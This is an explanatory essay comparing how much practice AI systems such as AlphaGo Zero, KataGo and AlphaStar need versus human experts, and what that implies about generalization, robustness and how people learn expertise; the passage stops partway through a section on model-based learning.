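# The gap in experience between AI and human experts, and what it implies about generalization

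## What is the experience gap, and why might it matter for generalization?

The experience gap is the difference between how much practice or data an AI system needs to reach a level of skill and how much a person needs. The usual example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee had probably played around 50,000 games in his life, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). AlphaGo had learned from at least 100 million games, about 2,000 times as many, and had played nearly all of them against itself.

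This difference has two possible interpretations. The program may be strong because it has met almost every kind of position, in which case it should play poorly in kinds it has not met. Or it may have learned principles that also hold in unfamiliar positions, but needed far more experience than Lee to learn them. Match results do not show which is right, because most positions in ordinary games are of familiar kinds.

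### The argument from the gap

The closest published version of this argument is in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where Chollet (2019) says that unlimited training data lets developers increase a system's skill at a task without improving its ability to handle new situations. The argument has five steps when applied to Go.

1. People reach mastery from little experience. (Evidence: estimates of how many games professionals play.)
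2. So little experience cannot cover the situations that may arise. (Evidence: a count of possible positions.)
3. People must therefore have learned something that generalizes, which means that it works in situations they did not meet in training. (Inference.)
4. AI systems reach the same level only with vast experience. (Evidence, though only about the programs that people have built so far.)
5. The skill of AI systems may therefore rest on coverage, the share of possible situations that training included or came close to, and may fail where coverage ends. (Inference.)

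Go has about 10^172 possible positions, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). A human player who saw 300 positions in each of 50,000 games would have seen 15 million, and the same calculation for AlphaGo gives about 30 billion. No Go player, human or machine, has seen more than a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so AlphaGo must generalize to some extent, though how far is disputed.

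Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations together with good actions. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and returns the matching action. The table can generalize only as far as its measure of similarity allows, and adding data does not change that limit. It could still master any video game for which its makers can generate unlimited data, because they can cover the possible situations densely enough that a close match always exists. Chollet calls this local generalization, which means success on new examples of a familiar kind. Broad generalization extends to situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. The distinction matters under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it trained on. In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence placed deep learning systems close to the lookup table.

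Covering a space densely takes a lot of training data. In *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) calculated how much for two-player games whose positions are points in a continuous space of d dimensions. Their learner judges a new position by its nearest neighbours in the training data. To estimate the value of every position to within an error ε, it needs on the order of ε^−(d+4) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore multiplies the training by 2^(d+4), which is 64 in two dimensions and about 16,000 in ten. They also proved that no method can guarantee better than about ε^−(d+2) across all such games. Go positions do not form a continuous space, so these figures do not apply to Go directly. But it is probably still true that a learner that manages with little data must have an inductive bias, a prior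 preference for some explanations over others, that happens to suit the game. This is good support for the claim that people have something general to draw on.

It is less clear whether they learned it from Go. Critics told Lake and colleagues that the comparison is unfair, since a person comes to a new game with years of experience, including of other games, while the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed that people have a much richer starting point, and replied that this was their point, because machines lack those ingredients, wherever people got them. Recent evidence suggests that the starting point accounts for a good part of the experience gap. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers withheld the training targets for one skill, let a model learn everything else, and then restored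 the targets. The withheld skill was chess, web text or a text notation for molecules. Once a model's general progress had reached the point at which normally trained models pick up the skill, it needed only 30%, 24% and 38% respectively of the data that a model starting from scratch needed.

The step from vast experience to reliance on coverage is the weakest of the five. A system might need a great many games because it stores them, or because it is slow to extract general rules from them. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can expect that person to learn other things. A chess program may have acquired its skill another way, so we can't conclude the same about it. This removes one reason to credit the program with understanding, but it gives no reason to deny that the program understands,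 though people sometimes mistake it for proof.

Lake and colleagues did offer a positive reason. A skilled Go player can adapt to a triangular board, or to a version in which the first capture wins, without relearning the game from scratch. They expected AlphaGo to need reprogramming and retraining for many such variants. They based this on AlphaGo's design and did not test it experimentally.

### Sample efficiency, average performance and robustness

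The argument draws a conclusion about how a system fails from how fast it learns, but it leaves out three properties that can vary separately.

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel spoke with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who believes that current models generalize far worse than people. Patel distinguished sample efficiency from the question of why it is harder to teach a model what one wants than to teach a person, regardless of the amount of data.

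Average performance is the score a player can expect in the kinds of situation that training contained. Write r(x, s) for the score of player x in situation s, and D for the training distribution, which specifies how often each situation occurs. Then

A(x) = E[r(x, s)], with s drawn from D.

Robustness is continued good performance in the worst case, including when an opponent picks the situation. The corresponding quantity is the lowest score over the set S of all allowed situations:

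W(x) = min r(x, s), over all s in S.

Suppose a program wins every game except those that reach one odd formation, which occurs once in a million ordinary games. Its average score is 0.999999 and its worst-case score is 0. A tournament of normal length would be unlikely to reveal the flaw, but an opponent who knows how to reach the formation would win every time.

For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, game theorists measure the worst case by exploitability: how much the best possible opponent gains against a player, compared with the result of perfect play by both sides. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives a compact formula, which in the present notation reads

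e(x) = max u(y, x) − v*, over all opponents y.

Here u(y, x) is the opponent's expected result against x. The opponent y that achieves the maximum is the best response, and v* is the value of the game, the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players draw lots for colours, v* is one half by symmetry. A program that some opponent can beat every time therefore has an exploitability of 1 − ½ = ½, the highest possible.

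Exploitability is a coarse measure. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a strong chess program with one fatal weakness is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard the weakness is to find, for instance by how much training an attacker needs. In large games they have to train an attacker in practice anyway, because computing the true best response would require searching the whole tree of possible games.

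Robustness, generalization and sample efficiency don't always occur together. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible continuation is perfectly robust, but Chollet denies that it generalizes, since nothing in the game is new to it. A beginner who picks up a sound rule of thumb in ten games has learned efficiently but may still fall for the first trap that breaks the rule. So low sample efficiency does not by itself entail fragility, and inferring one from the other requires some account of what the system learned in training.

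### How a self-play program learns

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, received the rules of Go but no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the method. DeepMind then extended it to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero, and many later programs copy it.

Its central component is a neural network that takes a position s and outputs a pair (p, v). The list p gives a probability for each move, and these probabilities serve as proposals. The number v estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

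Tree search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing, improves on these proposals. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training; researchers state the amount of search as visits per move. In every simulation the program walks down the tree of continuations, and at each position it takes the move a with the largest sum Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve a closer look:

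U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(visits to all moves at s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits the move has had, and c sets how much the search explores. The bonus is larger for moves with a high P and a low N. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the averages for all the moves on the path. After the last simulation, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

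In self-play the program plays both sides in this manner and records, for each position, the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z (+1 or −1). Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c′‖θ‖².

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalizes proposals that differ from the outcome of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. The adjusted network makes the next round of search stronger, which in turn provides better targets for training the network. Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

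The program's own play determines which positions it trains on. Silver and colleagues widened the range of positions by choosing the first 30 moves of each game partly at random and by adding noise to the network's proposals. Even so, a formation that neither side has reason to aim for will seldom appear.

The other is that the network never receives an explanation. Human beginners learn early about ladders, chases in which one side repeatedly threatens capture, sometimes across the whole board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. A teacher can explain the idea in a minute, but the network has to infer it from search results and final scores. A system can therefore need enormous experience for a reason other than storing cases. This doesn't settle whether the network learned a general rule about ladders or memorized a great many examples.

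### Why self-play might produce robust play

A program in self-play faces an opponent that improves as it does and takes advantage of each of its mistakes. We would expect easy exploits to come up during training and the program to learn to avoid them. Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason to think Go programs are unusually hard to attack.

Theory supports the same conclusion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) builds on fictitious play, an older idealized model in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At equilibrium, the best response earns only the value of the game, so exploitability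 is zero.

The averaging is essential because a learner that trains only to beat its latest version can cycle forever. In rock-paper-scissors, it can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, while the average over its history approaches the unbeatable strategy of playing each move a third of the time. The theorem as stated does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which trained against its best current version instead of an average of its past and found strong but imperfect replies.

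Shah and colleagues studied a method closer to the real procedure, modelled on AlphaGo Zero. They proved that it converges to perfect play, with the error shrinking by a constant factor in each round, if three conditions hold: search must improve the estimates, the network must carry the improvement over to positions it has not seen, and exploration must visit a set of positions representative of the entire space. Their worked example met the exploration condition by sampling positions at random. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) extended the approach to games in which both sides move at once. Its guarantee has the same limit, covering the version of the algorithm that draws its training positions from a fixed distribution but not the version that generates them by self-play.

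The proofs of robustness assume good coverage, so they can't show whether self-play leaves parts of the game unexplored. The evidence for that has to come from how actual programs behave, and some of it already counts against the optimistic expectation. Wang and colleagues trained opponents that lose to amateurs but beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using what is now called the cyclic attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that KataGo remained beatable after extra training on such positions.

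### What each answer predicts

A defeat of this kind doesn't by itself show whether a player's skill comes from coverage or understanding. No player can play Go perfectly, so even one who understands the game well will have weaknesses. But we should expect different kinds of weaknesses depending on which explanation is right.

| Observation | If skill rests on coverage | If skill rests on general understanding |
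|---|---|---|
| Strength in positions unlike those in training | Falls steeply with distance from training | Declines slowly |
| Type of mistake | Blunders that much weaker players would avoid | Errors that only deep calculation exposes |
| Effort needed to find a weakness | Small beside the effort of training the program | Close to the effort of building a better player |
| Extra training on one weakness | Repairs that pattern and its near copies | Repairs the whole family |
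| Changed rules or board | Most of the skill disappears | Much of the skill carries over |

Mixed results are rather likely on general grounds. A program could handle most unfamiliar positions well and still fail badly in a few, because good average performance under distribution shift doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case. Evidence from the first row of the table is therefore more relevant to generalization, while evidence from an attacker is more relevant to robustness.

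The same predictions apply to people, whose expertise could also depend on familiar patterns, but it is hard to compare people and programs fairly. Wang and colleagues attacked a fixed program that did not learn from its losses, and they could query its network as often as they liked. Nobody has had that kind of access to a Go professional, who would also start to adapt after the first strange loss.

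## How much practice do human experts and AI systems get?

The usual figures for the experience gap in Go, 50,000 games for Lee Sedol and 100 million for AlphaGo, are rough. Lake and colleagues cite no source for Lee's total, and they reach AlphaGo's by adding up several rounds of retraining, each on 30 million games. Practice is better documented for chess players and for later programs.

### Human experts

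Chess players have numerical ratings, and a rating of about 2,200 marks a master. For *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) gave a questionnaire to 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year of their careers, the players estimated how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had studied or played with others, including in tournaments. Gobet and Campitelli added up the hours and used old rating lists to find when players had reached 2,200.

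The 34 players whose practice time before becoming masters could be calculated needed 11,053 hours on average. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, almost eight times as many. Some others practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The average master spent about 60% of those hours practising with other people. These totals are approximate because they rely on players' memories, in some cases of practice decades earlier.

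*Exploding the 10,000 hours myth* (Jarrett, 2014) gives an even wider range. It summarizes a review by the psychologist David Hambrick and his team, in which grandmasters from one study had put in between 832 and 24,284 hours of deliberate practice, meaning effortful training done only to improve. If these hours exclude ordinary games, the lower figure understates how much chess that player had seen. Even so, a comparison between "a human expert" and a program can change by a factor of eight or more depending on which expert we choose.

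Counting games gives much smaller numbers. The World Chess Federation's records cover 591 players who joined its international rating list between 1985 and 2006 and became grandmasters. They played a median of 390 rated games between joining the list and gaining the title, and those who reached the world's top ten played a median of 212. But until 1993 men needed a rating of 2,200 to join the list, so many players were already masters when the count began. The count also omits club games, casual games and study. A rated game may last four hours, so 390 games would take about 1,600 hours, spread over a median of seven and a half years.

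Go has no comparable survey, so Lake and colleagues' figure of 50,000 games for Lee needs a plausibility check. Lee was 33 when he played AlphaGo, so if he started at five, he would have had to play about five games a day for 28 years. At an hour per game, that is 50,000 hours, twice the total of the slowest chess master, although Lee's total includes games he played long after he had mastered Go. One participant in an online discussion of AlphaGo guessed that a professional with ten years' experience has played or watched more than 10,000 games. A reasonable range for games played is therefore 10,000 to 50,000.

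### Programs that learn board games

Developers of self-play programs publish exact counts of training games. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, once for three days and once for about 40 days with a larger network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). KataGo's main run lasted 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (Wu, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

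| Training run | Self-play games | Simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 |
| KataGo, 19 days | 4.2 million | about 400 on average |

KataGo's average combines full and shorter searches. For most of the run, the program searched 1,000 positions on a random quarter of its turns and 200 on the rest. The network learned which moves to propose only from the turns with a full search. The shorter searches let the program finish more games, which gave the network more results for learning to judge who is winning.

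The gap at equal skill is smaller than these totals suggest, because the programs kept training after they surpassed the best human players. After 36 of its 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaZero did so after 8 of its 34 hours. If the programs played at a steady rate, AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million games by that point and AlphaZero about 5 million.

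AlphaZero therefore needed twice as many games, but it searched half as much on each move. Multiplying games by simulations per move gives about 4 billion for both programs, so they did about the same total amount of search. The number of games alone is thus a poor measure of how much a program had to work through.

Clock time is a worse measure of practice. AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours and a human master practices for 11,000 hours, but 5,000 chips generated AlphaZero's games in parallel.

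The amount of training also depends on engineering. Wu estimates that KataGo used computation about 50 times more efficiently in training than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Part of the improvement came from richer feedback. AlphaZero learns only who won, whereas KataGo also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If a game is lost in one corner, the error in the ownership prediction appears in that corner. Without these extra targets, KataGo took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength in a two-day test.

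Wang and colleagues estimate that training the latest KataGo network they studied took the equivalent of at least 15,900 days on a single graphics processor, about 30 times as much computation as the 19-day run. The estimate assumes the later training did not save far more work by reusing stored results.

### Video games, text and driving

Practice totals for video games are usually given in years of play. Published totals for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, differ by a factor of 300 because they count different things.

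The smaller figure is for the January 2019 version. DeepMind, as quoted by bit-tech, said that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play during a 14-day run. At ten minutes a game, that is about 10 million games per agent. The larger figure, 60,000 years, is quoted for the October 2019 version. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that this version came from a league of 12 agents that trained for 44 days. If the 60,000 years cover the whole league, each agent played for about 5,000 years.

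DeepMind (2019) explains that the October league began only with agents that had imitated human games, while earlier training had built on agents from past experiments. The January total may therefore omit some practice that the January agents inherited from those experiments.

If a StarCraft professional has played for 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years without a break, then one January agent has played about 90 times as much, one October agent 2,200 times as much, and the whole October league 26,000 times as much. The figure for one agent is closer to a person's own practice, although each agent also benefited from opponents that had learned alongside it.

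OpenAI reported a similar total for OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. It had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game in ten months. That is about 20,000 times the practice of a professional with 20,000 hours, or about 100,000 times if we count each of the five characters it controlled separately.

The difference is larger for language. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 27 trillion words at three words per four tokens. A child is commonly estimated to hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, which makes the ratio at least 270,000. Reading for two hours a day over 50 years of adulthood adds roughly 550 million words, which lowers the ratio to about 40,000. But the models' training text covers over a hundred languages and the subject matter of many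 professions, and no single person learns all of that. The ratio for any one skill could therefore be much smaller, but nobody knows how to divide the text between skills.

The comparison is least reliable for driving. British learners take about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice before they pass their test. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At 20 miles an hour, that is over 6 million hours, or about 95,000 times the learner's 67. However, most of those miles were driven in ordinary service, and nobody has shown that the system needed them to learn. Learners also start with years of watching traffic as passengers and pedestrians, and they are still poor drivers when they pass the test. Waymo's cars have driven about 600 times as many hours as a person with 10,000 hours at the wheel.

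### The Go comparison in four units

Go allows a more careful calculation. The table compares Lee, at the high estimate of 50,000 games, with AlphaGo Zero's complete three-day run.

| Unit | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 50,000 | 4.9 million | 98 |
| Games played and studied | 150,000 | 4.9 million | 33 |
| Board positions in those games | 30 million | 980 million | 33 |
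| Positions examined in thought or search | 180 million | 1.6 trillion | 8,700 |

The first row is simple division, and already gives a ratio 20 times smaller than the 2,000 for the original AlphaGo.

The second row adds 100,000 games that Lee might have studied but not played. This figure comes from the same online discussion, where it was an upper estimate for a professional with ten years' experience. AlphaGo Zero's total stays the same because it trained only on its own games.

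The third row of the table depends on the length of a game. The 160,000 human games AlphaGo first learned from contained 28.4 million positions, or about 178 per game. KataGo recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games, and since it recorded about a quarter of its turns, its games lasted about 230 moves. The table uses 200 for both humans and machines, which is closer to these records than the 300 in the earlier estimate. Counting positions instead of games leaves the ratio unchanged, because human and machine games are similar in length.

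The last row depends most on assumptions. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each of its 980 million moves and evaluated roughly one position per simulation. For Lee, we assume 50,000 hours of play at one imagined position per second. We don't know the true rate, but at ten positions per second the ratio would be about 870, still far higher than in any other row.

### What should count as experience?

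The human total should include games a player has studied. Campitelli and Gobet (2008), in *The role of practice in chess*, found that reading books and using databases of games were important for reaching a high level. It is less clear how much each studied game should count, since a player may spend an afternoon on one annotated game and ten seconds on the next.

The participant who proposed 100,000 studied games used the number to argue that the gap hardly exists. At 200 positions per game, that is 20 million positions, not far below the 28.4 million in AlphaGo's collection of human games. The games a human studies are also better chosen, since teachers and editors pick out instructive ones.

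The first of two problems with this argument is the number, which works out to 27 games a day for ten years. Another participant thought that was too high and suggested tens of thousands of games in total, because professionals study games closely and also spend time on openings and on problems about whether a group of stones can survive. The first participant replied that students at dedicated Go schools skim game collections and watch each other play all day, so 27 might even be low, but neither participant had data.

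The more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out most of AlphaGo's training. After learning from human games, AlphaGo played at least 30 million games against itself. It had also seen each position in the human games nearly 190 times, since by the participants' calculation its network processed 5.4 billion positions in that first phase. Silver and colleagues later trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on human games alone. It predicted professional moves well, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training. So a collection of games about as large as a professional's did not produce a program of Lee's strength, and the estimate doesn't show that the gap closes.

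Another objection is that players can also learn from variations they think through without playing. A professional may consider dozens of continuations before placing a stone. If we count these for Lee but count only the positions on the board for AlphaGo Zero, Lee's total is 180 million and AlphaGo Zero's is 980 million, so the ratio falls to about 5. But AlphaGo Zero also learns from continuations it never plays, since its network trains on the search results. Counting them on both sides raises the ratio into the thousands, so the objection makes the gap larger when applied consistently.

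We could also argue that imagined positions don't count as experience for either the network or the player, because both evaluate them using what they already know. On that view, only finished games count, because only their results come from outside the learner's own judgement. The comparison then uses the first two rows of the table.

The last dispute is over whether inherited knowledge counts as experience. Lee could learn Go strategy that others had already worked out. Silver and colleagues write that people gathered their knowledge of the game from "millions of games played over thousands of years" and condensed it into patterns, proverbs and books. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of this knowledge in days. If the millions of games behind Lee's education count as his experience, his total is of the same order of magnitude as the program's.

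Another forum estimate compares AlphaGo Zero with everyone who has ever played Go. It assumes that 120 million people in history each played two games a day for 60 years, or 44,000 games, for a total of about 5 trillion. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after about 5 million games, which would make it a million times more efficient than human civilization.

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs are not credible. Two games a day for 60 years is close to Lee's own total, and most Go players are casual. Even if the average were 100 games, the total would still be 12 billion, or about 2,400 times AlphaGo Zero's. But later players learned nothing from most of these games, such as unrecorded games between beginners. If one game in 2,400 added to shared knowledge of Go, the number of human games that contributed would equal AlphaGo Zero's total. Nobody can measure that fraction, so the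 estimate shows only that the gap could reverse, not that it does, when we count all the play it took for expert Go to exist.

That is a different question from how much an individual needs. Lee inherited knowledge through lessons, books and other people's games, so a count of the hours he spent on Go already includes all of it, and a count that includes studied games covers part of it. Inheritance makes each hour more valuable, because a good teacher can pass on in an hour conclusions that took earlier players many games to reach. People also bring general abilities to the board from evolution and the rest of their lives, which no count of Go games includes.

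Programs can also learn from other players' experience. Vinyals and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate recordings of human games, and it ranked above 84% of human players before any self-play. During self-play they penalized it for departing too far from the human style, since it was very unlikely to discover complicated strategies by chance. Counting only AlphaStar's years of self-play therefore understates its experience, just as counting only Lee's own games understates his. AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner case because it started from the rules alone, but no human is known to have reached professional strength that way.

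### The size of the gap

In Go, the lowest defensible ratio is about 16. It compares the two at similar skill, dividing AlphaGo Zero's 2.5 million games by 150,000 for Lee, a figure that includes a generous allowance for study. The highest ratio for a program of that generation is 500, which divides AlphaZero's 5 million games by 10,000 for a professional who has played only that many. A self-play program of 2017 therefore needed between 16 and 500 times as many games as a professional to reach the level at which AlphaGo beat Lee. The well-known factor of 2,000 describes an earlier, less efficient program.

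Lake and colleagues proposed that the field aim for a professional-level Go program that learns from only 50,000 games. KataGo's main run, with all its improvements, used 84 times as many, though it ended well above professional level. The ratios of AI to human practice are mostly larger outside Go, between roughly 90 and 26,000 for StarCraft and tens of thousands or more for text, but they rest on weaker assumptions about what a person has practised and what the system needed.

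## How do people become experts with so little practice?

Psychologists have five main explanations for how people reach expert level with so much less practice than self-play programs. Experts may recognize many familiar patterns, practise especially effectively, look further ahead than beginners, build a mental model of the task, or learn from what others tell them. All five could be true of the same player, but they lead to different predictions about unfamiliar situations, so it matters how much each contributes.

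### Familiar patterns

A chunk is a familiar pattern that an expert stores and recognizes as one unit, such as a castled king with the pawns that shelter it. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) looked for chunks by having three players, from a novice to a master, rebuild chess positions. In one task, the player copied a position that stayed in view. In the other, the player saw the position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. Chase and Simon counted pieces as one chunk if the player placed them between two glances at the original or between two long pauses.

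People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. A beginner at chess might therefore remember seven pieces, while a master remembers seven chunks, each a pattern of several pieces. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (Chang and Lane, 2018) describes Chase and Simon's proposal that recognizing a pattern also brings to mind a move that goes with it. The master can then consider a few good moves instead of every legal one. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly proposes moves for its search.

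Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used computer simulations to estimate that a master stores about 50,000 chunks, though the psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was too many. The theory assumes that learning one chunk takes about eight seconds. At that rate a player could memorize 50,000 chunks in 111 hours, which is 1% of the average practice time of the Argentinian masters. So memorizing patterns can't take up most of a master's practice. The rest presumably goes into finding the patterns worth storing and learning which moves suit them.

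In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon (1998) confirmed that pauses of two seconds are a good guide to where one chunk ends and the next begins. But their masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. They concluded that masters also have templates, larger structures in long-term memory. A template has a fixed core, such as the pawn formation typical of an opening, and slots for details that vary, such as where a knight stands. One template can therefore fit many related positions.

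Good chess at high speed is weak evidence that pattern recognition is enough by itself for expert play. Supporters of the pattern theory cite Garry Kasparov's strong play against many opponents at once, and the fact that good speed-chess players are usually good at normal chess too, because neither format seems to leave much time for calculation. But Chang and Lane found in earlier work that speed-chess players spend considerable time on key moves and play the others very quickly, and that stronger players calculate more and do it better.

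### Deliberate practice

The psychologist Anders Ericsson attributed expertise to deliberate practice, effortful training that people usually don't enjoy and can keep up for only a few hours a day. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violin students how much they had practised alone. The best students had practised for about 10,000 hours, good students for 8,000 and future music teachers for 5,000. Ericsson's group concluded that practice largely accounts for differences in performance, and that innate talent matters little apart from a few physical traits such as height.

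Later studies of chess found a weaker relationship. Chang and Lane summarize a meta-analysis by David Hambrick and colleagues, in which deliberate practice explained 34% of the variance in skill. Variance measures how widely players' ratings spread around the average. The 34% is the square of the correlation between practice and rating, so the correlation is about 0.58.

This figure includes a correction for measurement error, since mistakes in remembered hours make the observed correlation too low. The corrected correlation is

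r′ = r / √(a · b),

where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Researchers have used 0.8 for practice and 0.91 for chess ratings. In the Argentinian survey, the correlation between solitary practice and rating was 0.42. The correction raises it to 0.49, and the explained variance from 18% to 24%.

Ericsson objected that the meta-analysis ignored forgetting, injuries and the different value of different kinds of practice. Hambrick's group replied that they had used the same kind of data as Ericsson's own study of musicians, and had included a chess study he often cited approvingly. Their reply is fair in that Ericsson had accepted similar data elsewhere, but that doesn't make remembered hours a good measure of how well someone practised.

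Campitelli and Gobet found that rating correlated more strongly with practice with other people, including tournament games (0.54), than with solitary practice (0.42). This is a different problem for Ericsson's account, because he did not count performances such as tournament games as deliberate practice.

People also differ in how much they gain from each hour of practice. Chang and Lane describe a young girl who reached an exceptional level at chess after little study or other chess experience. She also did exceptionally well on a test of visual short-term memory. In their second study, of 77 adult players, they found that measures of intelligence helped predict ratings even after controlling for practice. They define natural ability as the ability to profit from experience in a domain, which is close to what machine learning researchers call sample efficiency.

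Even if deliberate practice explained all the variance, it would only explain why some people play better than others. Abilities that everyone shares can't explain those differences, but they could be the main reason 10,000 hours are enough for a human and not for a program. Deliberate practice probably does explain a small part of the experience gap. A player who keeps misjudging one kind of endgame can spend a week on it, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained on whatever came up in its own games.

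### Planning ahead

How far chess players look ahead is hard to measure because nobody has a model that accurately predicts individual players' moves, so *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs et al., 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, far too many to memorize.

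The researchers built a computer model of a player and adjusted its settings until its choices resembled those of a particular person. The model judges a position by counting certain patterns of pieces and weighting each one. It then looks ahead along the most promising moves and drops the poor ones. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person would. The researchers used the best-fitting settings to estimate how far the person plans, how often they overlook something and how accurately they weigh the patterns.

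Thirty people played the game over five sessions. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points on average, enough to win about 63% of games against a player of their original strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to planning about one move deeper and 46 to fewer oversights. The weights became slightly less accurate, which lowered ratings by about 7 points, and the remaining 15 or so points are unexplained.

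Search depth also grew among 1,000 users of a phone app during their first 100 games. The weights in the model fitted to these players improved too, from a lower starting point. The estimated depths of four to six moves are probably too high, because they fall if the model stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its decision. Depth still increases with practice under that rule.

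Deeper planning may itself depend on pattern recognition. In a memory test, the better players were especially good at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to judge positions. If they also recognize these patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and look further ahead.

Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, call the game in van Opheusden and colleagues' laboratory experiment relatively simple. Its important patterns are easy to spot, whereas chess and Go have many that are not obvious. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts in chess and Go to gain from learning new patterns as well as from planning, so the small role of pattern weights in their experiment may not carry over to those games.

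### Building a model of the task

Lake and colleagues distinguish pattern recognition from model building. Pattern recognition connects situations with good actions, whereas a model of what causes what lets a learner work out the effect of an action it has never tried.

"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" (Lake et al., 2017) uses Frostbite as its main example, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, played Frostbite for 924 hours. It still performed less than 10% as well as a professional games tester who had practiced for about two hours. A later version reached 96% of the tester's level. Two of Lake's co-authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then matched the tester's score within 20 minutes.

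A person who understands Frostbite can also take up a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment. DQN would need retraining, because it learned only which actions lead to a high score.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a program called EMPA that learns such models. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object was a plain coloured block, so players could not guess what it was from its appearance. EMPA searches for the rules of a game, θ, that best explain what it has observed. After a sequence of game states s and actions a, it uses Bayes' rule to score each possible set of rules:

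P(θ | s, a) ∝ P(s | θ, a) · P(θ).

The first factor on the right is the probability of the observations if the rules are θ, and the second is the probability of those rules before the game starts. EMPA then uses the most probable rules to plan its actions. It also deliberately brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch.

A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible sets of rules. But if each observation ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, 125 observations would be enough to find the right one. Real observations are not so well chosen, but the calculation helps explain why people can generally finish these games within 1,000 actions.

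Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / actions taken).

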